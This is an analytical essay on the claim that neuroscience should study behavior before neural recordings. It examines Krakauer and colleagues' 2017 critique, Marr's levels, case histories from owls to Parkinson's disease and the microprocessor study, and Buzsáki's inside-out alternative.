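# Replies to the claim that neuroscience must put behavior before neural recording

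## What does the behavior-first claim say, and what supports it?

Much of neuroscience, the study of nervous systems, aims to explain behavior, such as how a barn owl finds prey in the dark or how a person learns to use a new tool. Some scientists first work out what the animal does, by watching it or giving it carefully designed tasks, and then look for the neurons responsible. Others start with the neurons and hope to explain the behavior from there. The behavior-first claim is that scientists should usually study a behavior in detail before they study the neural circuits that produce it. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out some operation.

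The present dispute dates from February 2017, when five neuroscientists with different specialties criticized the direction of their field in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, studies movement, and Asif Ghazanfar studies how marmoset monkeys call to one another. Malcolm MacIver had worked on prey capture in electric fish, David Poeppel on speech and language, and Alex Gomez-Marin on the measurement of animal behavior. They objected to reductionism, which here means the belief that a full enough account of neurons will also explain behavior.

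The critique came at a time of great enthusiasm for new instruments. Neuroscientists can record, which means measuring the activity of neurons without changing it, or intervene, which means changing part of the system, for instance by silencing some neurons, to see what else changes. By 2017 both methods had become far more powerful. Optogenetics, which genetically makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, let experimenters switch those neurons on or off. Other tools recorded large numbers of neurons at once, and laboratories were mapping connectomes, diagrams of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Public money was also going into new tools. A 2017 Atlantic article on the critique described the BRAIN Initiative, launched by Barack Obama in 2013, as a $115 million plan to develop still better technologies.

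Krakauer and his co-authors thought that behavior had become a hasty add-on in papers full of techniques. They wanted behavioral decomposition, which means breaking a behavior into component processes by designing tasks and measuring performance, without looking at neurons. In an April 2026 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, Krakauer mentioned an example from research on learning, where two numbers, a learning rate and a retention factor, predict much of what people do. Such a model usually takes the form x(n+1) = a·x(n) + b·e(n), where x(n) is the correction a person applies on attempt n and e(n) is the error on that attempt. The learning rate, b, is the share of the error the person corrects next time, and the retention factor, a, is the share of the old correction that survives. Suppose a cursor on a screen moves 30 degrees away from where the hand is aiming, with a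 = 0.95 and b = 0.2. The correction is then 6 degrees on the second attempt and 10.5 on the third. Although the equation doesn't mention neurons, a physiologist can use it to decide what to look for in the brain, such as activity that tracks the error or the stored correction.

### Marr's three levels

The idea that such a description should come first owes much to David Marr, a British neuroscientist whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982. Marr held that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) defines all three. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why, which means at least stating which outputs go with which inputs. The algorithmic level specifies the representations the system uses and the steps by which it transforms them. The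 implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as cells and synapses.

Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register, an example summarized in the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computation is addition, including its rules about zero and the rule that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation is wires and transistors. A clerk can run the same algorithm with pencil and paper, and a machine that counts in binary can do the same sums with a different algorithm. Marr counted four levels in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, and Krakauer and colleagues regarded arguments over the number as a distraction.

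Krakauer and colleagues drew on Marr, who thought it much harder to infer an algorithm from the hardware than to reach it by analyzing the problem the system has to solve. He compared studying perception through neurons to studying a bird's flight through its feathers, and they added that bats fly without feathers. They also used the analogy of chess, which a person can understand completely without knowing what the pieces are made of.

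But researchers can accept the three levels without working through them from the top, so that order needs a separate argument. Van Bree describes some research programs that start from biology and use it to constrain the algorithm, and others that start from competing algorithms and work up and down from there.

### The argument

The argument in the 2017 paper runs through several pages and a set of diagrams. It has five premises.

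1. Nobody knows in advance which neural activity matters for a given behavior.
2. The mapping between neural activity and behavior is many-to-many.
3. Intervention yields causal claims, but not an understanding of the algorithm.
4. Scientists interpret neural results in concepts that come from behavioral work.
5. Past successes in explaining behavior began with behavior.

The first of these is about search. Neural tissue can produce a vast range of activity patterns, including some that occur only in tissue kept alive in a dish. An animal in normal life uses a fraction of them. A laboratory task can be so artificial that it evokes activity the animal never otherwise uses, and a scientist can't tell this from the recording. In 2026 Krakauer gave the example of running. A runner's legs and arms move while the runner breathes and the heart beats, so a scientist who wants to know how the spinal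 cord produces running has to decide beforehand which of these the recordings should match.

Research on larval zebrafish shows how observing behavior first can help researchers interpret neural recordings. When a young fish detects prey, its eyes turn inwards together, and Krakauer and colleagues reported that this movement occurs in no other behavior. Researchers learned this from freely swimming fish. An experimenter who knows this can hold a fish still in agar, show it artificial prey on a screen, and tell from its eyes when it is hunting, and therefore which neural activity is related to hunting.

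Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who develops better recording instruments, told The Atlantic that the real gap was at the level of groups of neurons, and that earlier methods had been like watching television one pixel at a time. Krakauer answered that this swaps "neuron" for "neural circuit" and repeats the mistake. He has a point about choosing which patterns matter, because a recording of every neuron contains more patterns to choose from. But the fuller recordings that better instruments provide might still make the choice easier.

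Researchers who start with behavior do not know in advance what matters either. Krakauer and colleagues count a laboratory response as behavior only once someone has shown that it is relevant to the animal's natural life. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, doubts that this test can be applied to generalists such as mice and humans. He argues that the common laboratory mouse's native habitat is now the animal facility, and that schoolchildren memorize lists just as subjects in "artificial" memory experiments do. He adds that most behaviors lack a formal theory that specifies what to measure.

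The mapping between neural activity and behavior is many-to-many. Different circuits or activity patterns can produce the same behavior, which biologists call degeneracy, and one circuit can take part in several behaviors. Philosophers have long used a related idea, multiple realizability, to argue against reductionism. A complete account of one circuit may therefore describe only one way of producing a behavior. Krakauer said on The Jim Rutt Show that a scientist can show some activity to be necessary and sufficient for a behavior in a given experiment while eight other routes to the same behavior go unnoticed.

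Degeneracy does not show that behavior should be studied before neural activity, though. If several circuits can produce the same behavior, observing that behavior cannot identify the circuit, and may not identify the algorithm either. Krakauer accepts this. In the same interview, he said that an animal might locate a sound by either of two algorithms, and that neural data can then show which one it uses. Degeneracy is a good reason to distrust either kind of evidence alone.

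Much of the support for the behavior-first claim comes from its third premise, that a causal finding does not amount to understanding. Suppose an experimenter silences a group of neurons and an animal stops reaching for food. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as a causal finding but deny that it explains the behavior. Their test is whether the finding supplies the rules needed to make a robot do the same thing, and usually it does not. They also list what they call filler verbs, such as "involves", "regulates" and "underlies", which authors use to make a causal result or a correlation sound like an explanation. Their main example is a study in which two researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor and failed to recover its known design.

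Van Bree partly agrees with Krakauer and colleagues, who distinguish understanding a system from being able to manipulate it. He argues that even a proven causal link between a brain region and a mental function does not amount to a mechanism until someone explains how the parts interact to carry out the computation. But he would test whether scientists have that explanation by asking them to intervene and deliberately produce a different output. On his view, understanding includes the ability to manipulate, so the distinction is less sharp than Krakauer and colleagues made it.

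The fourth premise is that if a function belongs to a whole system, the words for it have to come from studying the whole system. Krakauer and colleagues used the philosopher William Bechtel's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. The parts do different things from the whole. A heart cell beats but its ion channels do not, and a circuit does not feel pain. Ascribing to a part what only the whole animal can do is called the mereological fallacy, and Krakauer and colleagues accused many interpreters of mirror neurons of committing it.

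Krakauer and colleagues supported this claim with the example of flocking birds. Simulated birds form realistic flocks by following a few simple rules, one of which is to steer towards the average heading of their neighbors. Krakauer and colleagues argued that dissecting single birds would not have revealed that rule. An early commentator, in Scientific American's *Is Neuroscience Limited by Tools or Ideas?*, found such appeals to emergence shaky because the simulations derive the flock from rules for individuals, which is what a reductionist hopes for. Both sides can be right, because the commentator was discussing whether the rules explain the flock, while Krakauer and colleagues were discussing how anyone came to look for the rules. People had watched flocks before they looked for the rules.

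Krakauer, MacIver and their coauthors supported the claim about past successes with four cases: slowed movement in Parkinson's disease, the way owls and gerbils locate sounds, the way electric fish avoid jamming each other's signals, and human motor learning. They also quoted the biologist Richard Dawkins, who noted that geneticists worked out the main principles of inheritance from external evidence long before anyone knew the structure of the gene. These are real successes, but three of the four neuroscience cases feature research by Krakauer or MacIver. Examples picked by advocates can show that starting with behavior is productive, but not how often starting with neural recording would have been productive.

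### How strong is the conclusion?

The premises could support conclusions of different strengths, and the defenders have not always drawn the same one. The weakest is that explaining behavior requires studying it at some point, which few would dispute. The commentator in Scientific American called the appeal for more work on natural behavior "timely but not really controversial". Krakauer wanted readers to draw a stronger conclusion. He told The Atlantic he was afraid colleagues would agree, carry on exactly as before, and add some better behavioral experiments.

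The 2017 paper goes further, calling behavioral research "for the most part, epistemologically prior" when the goal is to explain some behavior. This means that scientists generally have to know about the behavior before they can know what the neural data show. The abstract contains a similar qualification, "in most cases", but the final sentence states without qualification that the neural basis "cannot be properly characterized" without independent, detailed study of the behavior first. Krakauer put it more bluntly in The Atlantic, saying "You've got to do the behavior first" and comparing the alternative to flying a plane while building it.

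Different evidence would count against each of these versions. A single well-documented case in which neural data came first and taught researchers something new about a behavior would refute the claim that behavior must always come first. The same case would barely weaken the "for the most part" version, which is a claim about frequency. Krakauer and colleagues gave four examples for that version but no count. To refute the weakest version, a critic would need a successful explanation of a behavior that nobody had studied at any stage, and it is hard to see what that could be.

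"Neuroscience Needs Behavior" accepts in its opening paragraph that research on receptors or on the branches of single neurons can proceed without reference to behavior. It also acknowledges the value of intervention and calls behavioral analysis "another equally important approach", which is in some tension with the claim that behavior should come first. It says behavioral experiments are often a necessary first step, after which a "mutually beneficial knowledge loop" can develop, with findings about neurons feeding back into ideas about the algorithm. None of its authors opposed the new tools. One of them, Ghazanfar, told The Atlantic that he was using them in his own laboratory, after first spending seven years on the vocal behavior of marmosets. The authors and their critics therefore disagree mostly about how research should begin.

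### Who defends the claim now

Krakauer still puts behavior first, but in milder terms. In the April 2026 interview, he gave the order as the goal of the behavior, then the algorithm, then the neural correlates, because dissecting a behavior into an algorithm first is "often easier". A researcher could accept that reason and still start with neurons whenever the recordings are good. He was firmer about connectomes. He told The Jim Rutt Show that they are excellent libraries for a scientist who arrives with a hypothesis, but he compared reading explanations directly off the wiring to reading tea leaves. He answered "maybe" to the objection that recurring patterns in the wiring might suggest hypotheses by themselves, then expressed doubt.

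Others have defended related claims. In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (2020), Poeppel and Federico Adolfi asked scientists to take behavioral and neural evidence equally seriously, and added that the balance may tilt towards behavior. This is a weaker position than the one Poeppel had endorsed three years earlier. In *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021), Yael Niv argued that a well-designed behavioral experiment can often constrain theories of neural mechanism more tightly than many expensive neural studies.

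The most recent and most philosophical defense, De Marco's *The ontological status of behaviour* (2026), goes back to the "experimental neurosis" that Ivan Pavlov observed in the 1920s. Dogs that faced impossible discrimination tasks developed lasting disturbances. Later researchers followed such animals for years. One group tracked its sheep from the testing chamber to the barn and the pasture, and found that the whole pattern of their conduct had changed. De Marco argues from this history that a scientist can describe how a behavior is organized without knowing the mechanism, but can tell whether a neural process is learning, coping or illness only by looking at its role in behavior. He exempts simple reflexes, whose function may be clear from the mechanism, and he does not ask anyone to give up mechanistic research.

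If De Marco is right, the fourth premise holds for all but the simplest behaviors. But his asymmetry is about what neural findings mean, and has little bearing on whether to study behavior before recording. A laboratory could record for a year, study the behavior the year after, and interpret the recordings then. His argument supports behavior-first research only if one adds that recordings made without behavioral knowledge will usually be the wrong ones, which is the first premise.

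One of the critics' three main replies is that neural data can suggest hypotheses about behavior. In the most ambitious form of this reply, the inside-out approach, György Buzsáki proposes starting from brain mechanisms and deriving the categories of behavior from them. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), he objected that neuroscience had "inherited its vocabulary from philosophy and psychology". This attacks premise 4 and, if it succeeds, also weakens premise 1, because the recordings would then help show which activity matters.

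Defenders of intervention reply to premise 3. They argue that behavioral experiments and recordings can both leave several causal explanations possible, and that to choose between them, a scientist must change something in the brain and see what happens. If a claim about an algorithm is partly a claim about causes, then intervention contributes to understanding as well as testing it afterwards.

The remaining reply is that researchers should study behavior and mechanism together. *Neuroscience of Behavior*, from October 2025, argues in terms both camps could recognize that neural activity generates behavior, that behavior gives that activity its meaning, and that neither science is enough on its own. This reply puts the fifth premise at risk. Froemke counts all four of the 2017 cases as major successes, but he says their theories both led to experiments and were refined by them, and such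 a history may have no clear first step.

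## Do the critique's own examples show that behavior must come first?

Froemke's remark that such histories may have no clear first step is fairly easy to check, because most of the discoveries have dates. Krakauer and colleagues presented their four cases as examples of an "essential interplay" between theories of behavior and their neural implementation. They concluded that experiments on neurons work best when they test hypotheses from earlier behavioral research. The dates support that conclusion in only some of the cases.

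### Sound localization

A barn owl hunting in the dark has to tell from sound alone whether its prey is to the left or the right. It can use timing, because a sound from the left reaches its left ear slightly before its right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a nervous system could turn this time difference into a direction.

In his model, a nerve fiber from each ear runs along a row of cells, and the two fibers approach from opposite ends. The fibers act as delay lines, so a signal takes longer to reach the cells farther along. Each cell is a coincidence detector, which responds most when the signals from both ears arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the two signals coincide at the cell whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right. A sound from straight ahead reaches both ears at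 once and activates the cell in the middle. The position of the most active cell therefore indicates the direction of the sound, an arrangement neuroscientists call a place code.

Over the following decades, researchers looked for these parts in barn owls and largely confirmed the model. Krakauer and colleagues argued that the researchers could not have identified the circuit without knowing what problem the owl has to solve and what algorithm to look for. They found it "hard to imagine" that recordings, staining and anatomy alone would have led to such a rich explanation.

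Jeffress's theory came first, but it was already partly about neurons, since it described what nerve fibers and cells might do with the timing difference. Many other algorithms would also fit the behavior alone, which is turning towards a sound. And a physiologist who came across a row of cells, each preferring a slightly different time difference, might have worked out the place code without reading Jeffress, though there is no way to test this.

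The same case includes a discovery that came from neural data. Jeffress's model was a reasonable guess for mammals too, but physiologists found that gerbils and other mammals use a different algorithm, in work that Benedikt Grothe reviewed in 2003. In the usual account, the mammalian brain compares how strongly two broad groups of cells respond, one on each side of the brain, and precisely timed inhibition shapes those responses. Krakauer and colleagues treated this as a good example of degeneracy, and thought researchers would have been unlikely to identify either mechanism without a behavioral analysis. But because owls and gerbils solve the same problem, researchers needed neural data to tell their algorithms apart. Krakauer and colleagues concede this for the owl, whose algorithm they say "follows from the details of the circuit".

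### Slowness in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, a symptom called bradykinesia. They have also lost much of their dopamine, a chemical neurons use to signal to one another. Krakauer and colleagues argued that this loss does not explain the slowness, and that experiments on how patients reach for things came much closer to explaining it.

But the chemistry came decades before those experiments. Zecca, Pifl and colleagues (2021), in *Oleh Hornykiewicz, a giant in the understanding and treatment of Parkinson disease*, traced the link to 1919, when Konstantin Tretiakoff observed that pigmented neurons had disappeared from the substantia nigra, a region in the midbrain. In 1960 Hornykiewicz and Herbert Ehringer measured dopamine in the brains of people who had died with the disease and found it depleted in the caudate nucleus and putamen, which form most of the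 striatum. In July 1961 Hornykiewicz and the neurologist Walther Birkmayer gave five patients levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and people who had been unable to stand up began to walk. Hornykiewicz later said he had thought it best "to go directly to the human brain".

The reaching experiments date from 2007, when Krakauer and two collaborators studied seven patients. *Moving, fast and slow* (Herz and Brown, 2023) describes how the patients had to make 20 movements within a required range of speeds for each of several combinations of speed and distance. They succeeded and were as accurate as healthy people, but they needed more attempts, especially when the movement demanded rapid acceleration and braking. The experimenters concluded that patients could move fast but were unconsciously reluctant to spend the energy. In 2015 another team ran a similar experiment on mice and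 found cells in the striatum whose activity tracked the vigor of a movement. Suppressing those cells with light made the movements less vigorous.

Krakauer and colleagues accepted that dopamine loss causes the slowness, but denied that this explains why a lack of dopamine should make people slow. That is a fair point, since levodopa could help both patients who can't move fast and patients who are unwilling to. The 2007 experiment addressed this difference, and the mouse experiment built on that work.

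The case fits poorly, though, with the claim that behavior must come first. The detailed study of behavior came 47 years after the measurements of dopamine, and its interpretation relied on neuroscience, because the experimenters modeled their idea of "motor motivation" on dopamine's known role in seeking rewards. Doctors had described the slowness long before 1919, which a defender could cite in reply, but describing a symptom is much less than the detailed, independent study that the claim is about.

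Herz and Brown have also challenged the explanation. They noted that very slow movements use more energy than movements at a normal pace, and that patients use more energy to walk than healthy people do. Patients are also slow to relax their grip, which wastes energy. And if a patient's speeds vary around a lower average, enough attempts will produce some fast movements, whatever the patient is willing to do. Herz and Brown suggested that patients may instead have difficulty switching between holding still and moving. Most of this evidence is behavioral, which supports studying movement closely, but it also shows that explanations based on behavioral experiments can be as provisional as those based on neural recordings.

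More recent work on mice has ruled out the idea that rapid changes in dopamine set the vigor of ongoing movements. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, trained mice to press a lever for water. Destroying the dopamine neurons on the side of the brain opposite the pressing limb weakened the presses. Levodopa restored the presses without restoring dopamine's normal rapid rises and falls. In mice with intact dopamine neurons, using light to raise or lower dopamine for a second or two did not change the presses. A steady supply of dopamine therefore seems to be enough for vigorous movement. Timing how patients reach for targets could not have shown whether vigor depends on a steady supply or on brief pulses.

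### Electric fish and motor learning

Research on electric fish fits the recommended order best. Some fish generate a weak electric field and sense objects in dark water through distortions in it. *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology* dates the discovery of these weak signals to the 1950s. When two such fish meet and their fields have nearly the same frequency, each interferes with the other's sensing. They respond by moving their frequencies apart, which biologists call the jamming avoidance response. According to *A model for studying the energetics of sustained high frequency firing*, the fish with the higher frequency raises it by about 5 to 10 hertz, and the other lowers its own by a similar amount. For example, two fish at 400 and 402 hertz might end up at 392 and 410.

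Krakauer and colleagues traced the behavioral analysis to two researchers who, in 1963, picked up the electric field of a fish in a small tank, shifted its frequency slightly and played it back. Walter Heiligenberg later used such controlled signals to map the circuit from sensory input to motor output, producing perhaps the most complete account of any such circuit in a vertebrate.

The research that followed supports the behavior-first claim even more strongly. Researchers kept applying electrical distortions across the fish's whole body, which the fish treats as signals from other fish, whereas prey distorts the field over only a small patch of skin. The difference became clear only after MacIver and others had tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated the signals that prey would send to the brain. When experimenters then applied small, local distortions, they found a filtering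 system in the hindbrain. Competent physiologists had missed it for years because nobody knew enough about hunting to choose the right stimulus.

Krakauer and his co-authors do not count a mere "stimulus response" as behavior, but they allow that the 1963 researchers may have first come across jamming avoidance as one. If so, even the critique's best case may have begun with an artificial signal in a tank.

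Research on motor learning started with a circuit. Before he proposed his three levels, Marr believed that scientists could discover how the brain learns from errors by examining the wiring of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Krakauer and colleagues granted that later researchers made considerable progress this way. Behavioral experiments then showed that the cerebellum explains only part of motor learning. When a cursor moves at an angle to the hand, people correct their errors, repeat movements that have worked, and use deliberate strategies, all at once. People who receive instructions and see only where each movement ended solve the task differently from people who get no instructions and watch the cursor throughout, though their overall performance can still look like pure error correction.

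This is strong evidence for behavioral decomposition, because knowing how the cerebellum corrects errors would not have revealed the deliberate strategies. But the behavioral experiments corrected and extended an idea that had started from neurons, so they don't show that research on the cerebellum should have waited for them.

### Mirror neurons

The critique also describes two cases in which researchers learned less from neural data than they might have hoped. One concerns mirror neurons, which scientists reported in 1992 in the premotor cortex of monkeys, an area that helps plan movements. These cells fire both when a monkey performs an action with a particular goal and when it watches another individual do the same.

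An experimenter can read a monkey's goal from the activity of its mirror neurons when it reaches for food, and can read the same goal from the same cells when the monkey watches someone else reach. Many scientists drew the large conclusion that the monkey must understand what the other individual intends. As The Atlantic recounted, people went on to propose mirror neurons as the basis of empathy, language and even jazz.

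Krakauer and colleagues objected that the experiments did not separately test whether the monkey understood anything. The actions served only to make the cells fire, and no possible result would have counted against understanding. In their words, "an interpretation is being mistaken for a result". A proper test might give the monkey a choice it can get right only by working out what the other individual is about to do.

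They also saw the mereological fallacy in statements such as "mirror neurons understand intentions". Saying instead that the cells help the monkey to understand avoids the fallacy, but that claim needs evidence. The monkey has to show understanding in its behavior, and it should understand less when the cells are not working. The critique cited a 2009 review by Gregory Hickok for the conclusion that the evidence from human patients, as far as it goes, does not support such a role.

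The objection to the interpretation is convincing, but it has little to do with whether behavioral work comes before recording. The mistake was to draw the conclusion without a behavioral test. That test would have worked as well after 1992 as before, and only the recordings gave anyone a reason to run it.

### The microprocessor

The other cautionary case, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, and it is virtually identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections among 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up the chip. A simulation based on this map was accurate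 enough to run the original Atari games.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviors, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing. They knew that a good answer would describe how the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds two numbers, and then fetches the next instruction. They tested whether the standard methods would lead to anything like this description.

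To imitate experiments that damage part of a brain, they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one. The remaining 1,565 made no difference. (These published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

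A neuroscientist who got similar results from a brain might claim to have found the equivalent of *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording called that conclusion "grossly misleading" because each transistor contributes to some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and isn't specific to any game. They tried six other methods, with similar results.

| Method | What they found | Why it did not explain the chip |
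|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups with real roles, such as holding a value or inverting a signal | The groups did not show how the chip processes information |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seemed to prefer certain brightnesses | The strongly tuned examples had no direct connection with brightness |
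| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across the group, as in brains | Very simple interactions had produced the same pattern |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between parts of the chip | It also missed real influences, including one in *Pitfall* |
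| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components | Components that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | The match revealed little about how the chip works |

Jonas told The Atlantic that what he and his coauthor had extracted from their data was "so incredibly superficial", and that a comparable data set from a real brain would cost millions of dollars. Their data were complete, so a shortage of recordings can't explain the superficial results.

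Krakauer and colleagues blamed the failure on the lack of a behavioral hypothesis. They did not count ten seconds of an idle game as behavior, and they predicted that a complete recording of a person playing would have been no more useful. They suggested that an engineer copying the machine would first study the game, including the shapes on the screen, the scoring and the responses to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip produces them.

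The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the program, and the chip runs whatever program it receives. Someone could work out every rule of the game and still not know that the chip fetches and decodes instructions, because a chip with a very different design could run the same game. This is another example of degeneracy, and here it counts against starting with behavior. The critique includes no test of its alternative on the chip, so the alternative's success remains a prediction.

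Jonas and Kording agreed with part of this diagnosis. They thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that it would have helped to know in advance that processors contain adders. These suggestions favor careful task design and prior theory, but neither is a reason to study natural behavior, because repeating one operation is a very artificial task and the concept of an adder comes from the study of computers rather than games.

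Another possible reason for the failure is that the tools were weak. Jonas and Kording described their methods as classic ones that graduate students learn, and acknowledged that some could detect only linear relationships. The recordings also covered little more than the games starting up. They concluded that neuroscientists would not understand the processor "given the approaches they are currently taking", which does not rule out better approaches that still begin with the hardware. Beginning with the hardware had already produced a map of the transistors, which made it possible to build a simulation that runs the games. The map does rather well by the standard that Krakauer and colleagues proposed, which is whether a finding supplies the rules a robot would need to do the same thing. But a person could own a perfect copy of the chip and have no idea how it works, so the robot test is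 probably too easy to pass.

Or the chip may be too unlike a brain. A small team designed it over a few years, it has one type of transistor, and it does exactly the same thing every time. Brains evolved, contain hundreds of types of neurons and are noisy. A typical neuron also has at least several hundred times as many inputs as a transistor, and perhaps thousands of times as many. Jonas and Kording advised caution about generalizing for these reasons, but they argued that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. Its small size and predictability do make it easier. But a method that looks for patterns shared by many similar neurons could still work better on a brain than on a chip, where one broken transistor can stop everything.

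### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed artificial neural networks as a test system that avoids part of this problem. Each simple unit in such a network adds up weighted inputs from other units and passes on a transformed total. Researchers choose the overall layout, but the network acquires its weights through training on a task. Lindsay argued that a test system need not work like a brain, as long as it does not violate the assumptions behind the tools. These networks resemble brains more than a microprocessor does, and some networks trained to recognize objects can predict activity in the primate visual cortex.

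Experimenters can also observe and change every unit of a network, so they can check a tool's results. They use the tool to form a hypothesis about how the network performs its task, then alter the network to see whether the hypothesis predicts the result. If it does not, the tool has produced only a plausible story. Lindsay quoted the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding", which fairly describes what went wrong with mirror neurons.

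Jonas and Kording valued the chip because they already knew how it worked, but Lindsay saw an advantage in not knowing. Researchers who already know how a system works may credit a tool with a discovery that came from their own knowledge, and may test tools only on the kind of simple mechanism people expect to find. This is a good argument, but it leaves follow-up experiments as the only check on a tool's findings, and researchers would have to agree on what counts as a satisfactory explanation.

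Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one kind of stimulus must be important for processing it. Lindsay cited several studies of artificial networks in which such selectivity mattered much less than expected and was sometimes associated with worse performance. These studies support the suspicion that recordings can mislead, but they do not show that behavioral work would have prevented the mistake, because the researchers discovered it by examining and altering the networks.

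### Can a few successes establish a rule?

The critique cites four successes, along with failures that it blames on the neglect of behavior, but these examples don't show how often each order works. Suppose that 100 projects began with behavior and 100 with neurons, and that 40 in each group succeeded. The order would have made no difference, but an advocate of either one could still cite four of its successes and two of the other's failures. Lindsay noted a similar problem with analysis tools, whose reputation may be misleading when nobody hears about the data sets on which they revealed nothing. Behavioral theories can also fail, as Jeffress's model did for gerbils.

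A single case can still be useful evidence when it shows how one step made another possible. The best example is the research on electric fish. Experimenters had no reason to try small, local distortions until somebody had studied how the fish hunt, and the new stimulus led directly to a discovery in the brain. This is good evidence that ignorance of behavior can hold back research on neurons, even if the opposite order had worked just as often elsewhere.

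Whether the four cases follow the rule depends on what counts as studying behavior first. If a doctor's description of a slow patient is enough, the rule excludes almost no research on the neural basis of behavior. If the rule requires the detailed decomposition of behavior that Krakauer and colleagues recommend, the work on Parkinson's disease and on motor learning did not follow it, yet both made considerable progress.

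## Can research start from the brain and let it define behavior?

In all these cases, researchers broadly agreed on what they were trying to explain. Nobody doubted that owls locate sounds or that people with Parkinson's disease move slowly. There is less agreement about terms such as attention, memory and volition. György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University who has spent much of his career recording from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, thinks that if the categories of behavior are faulty, careful work within them will lead physiologists to look for things the brain does not contain.

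He first made this argument in a 2001 essay, which a journal rejected after one reviewer praised it and another dismissed it. Nearly two decades later he submitted the same text to a different journal as an experiment, and three of the four referees recommended publishing it with minor revisions. It appeared in 2020 as *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, a year after his book *The Brain from Inside Out* extended the argument.

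### The argument from inherited terms

Most of the words brain researchers use for behavior are older than neuroscience. Buzsáki's favorite example is a list from William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890), which includes attention, imagination, reasoning, emotion and will. He complains that scientists use such words both for the thing they want to explain and for the explanation, as when people say we remember because we have memory.

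An old word such as "greed" need not correspond to any one thing in the brain. Buzsáki imagines an experiment on greediness in which a scanner shows changes in three brain areas. The experimenters might say these areas are involved in greed, but the volunteers' breathing or heart rate may have changed too. Even if the experimenters rule that out, a critic can say that the task measured stinginess or selfishness. More scanning can't settle that dispute, because nobody agreed beforehand on what "greed" covers.

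Buzsáki adds that anatomists distinguish 52 areas of the human cortex, while philosophers and psychologists have proposed an almost unlimited number of functions. He compares modern brain maps to those of Franz Joseph Gall, who two centuries ago matched mental faculties to bumps on the skull. The example of greed is more convincing than the counting argument, which is weak because combinations of 52 areas could support far more than 52 functions.

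Buzsáki concluded that neuroscientists should work from the inside out and build a vocabulary of their own from patterns of brain activity. He also proposed a way to measure how well a description of behavior fits that activity. A neuron fires because of the neurons that connect to it, so a researcher who records enough of these partners should be able to predict when it fires. The researcher can also try to predict the same firing from a description of behavior, such as the animal's position in a maze. If the partners' activity predicts 80 percent of the variation in the neuron's firing and position predicts 75 percent, position describes nearly everything the neuron responds to. If position predicts only 30 percent, something else also affects the firing, perhaps smells or past experience.

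This test is sensible and doesn't require laboratories to agree on terms, but we can only use it to evaluate descriptions that somebody has already thought of. A large gap shows that position leaves something out, but not that the missing thing is smell. Some of the gap might also come from neural activity that doesn't affect behavior.

### The dispute over theta

Buzsáki's main example is the theta rhythm. When a rat runs, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about 5 to 12 times a second. Endre Grastyán, who studied cats in Hungary, thought this rhythm accompanied the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards something new. Other researchers proposed attention, perception or working memory. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, argued in 1969 that theta accompanied voluntary movement.

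As Grastyán's student, Buzsáki tried to refute Vanderwolf's theory linking theta to movement by finding theta in animals that were not moving. Whenever he or others succeeded, critics replied that the animal was planning to move. Nobody could define planning in neural terms, so no result could count against the theory. Buzsáki later joined Vanderwolf's laboratory, and by then researchers had linked theta to nearly every term in psychology. He wrote in 2001 that half a century of experiments had produced no agreed description.

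Buzsáki himself suggested that theta accompanies preparatory behaviors, which lead towards a goal, and is absent from consummatory ones such as eating, drinking and sleeping. In *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)* (2026), a Brain Inspired podcast debate from about 2020 re-released this year, he later described using this division to settle an argument. If food arrives every time a lever appears, rats start pressing the lever even though they don't need to press it to be fed. Researchers had argued at length over whether the pressing was preparatory or consummatory. Buzsáki put an electrode in the hippocampus, saw theta, and within an hour concluded that the pressing was preparatory.

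Buzsáki could use the recording to classify the puzzling behavior only if theta already separated the two classes in cases that everyone agreed on, such as eating. His essay cites a 1906 book by the physiologist Charles Sherrington as the source of these classes. So the recording was useful for placing the behavior in a category, but it did not supply the category.

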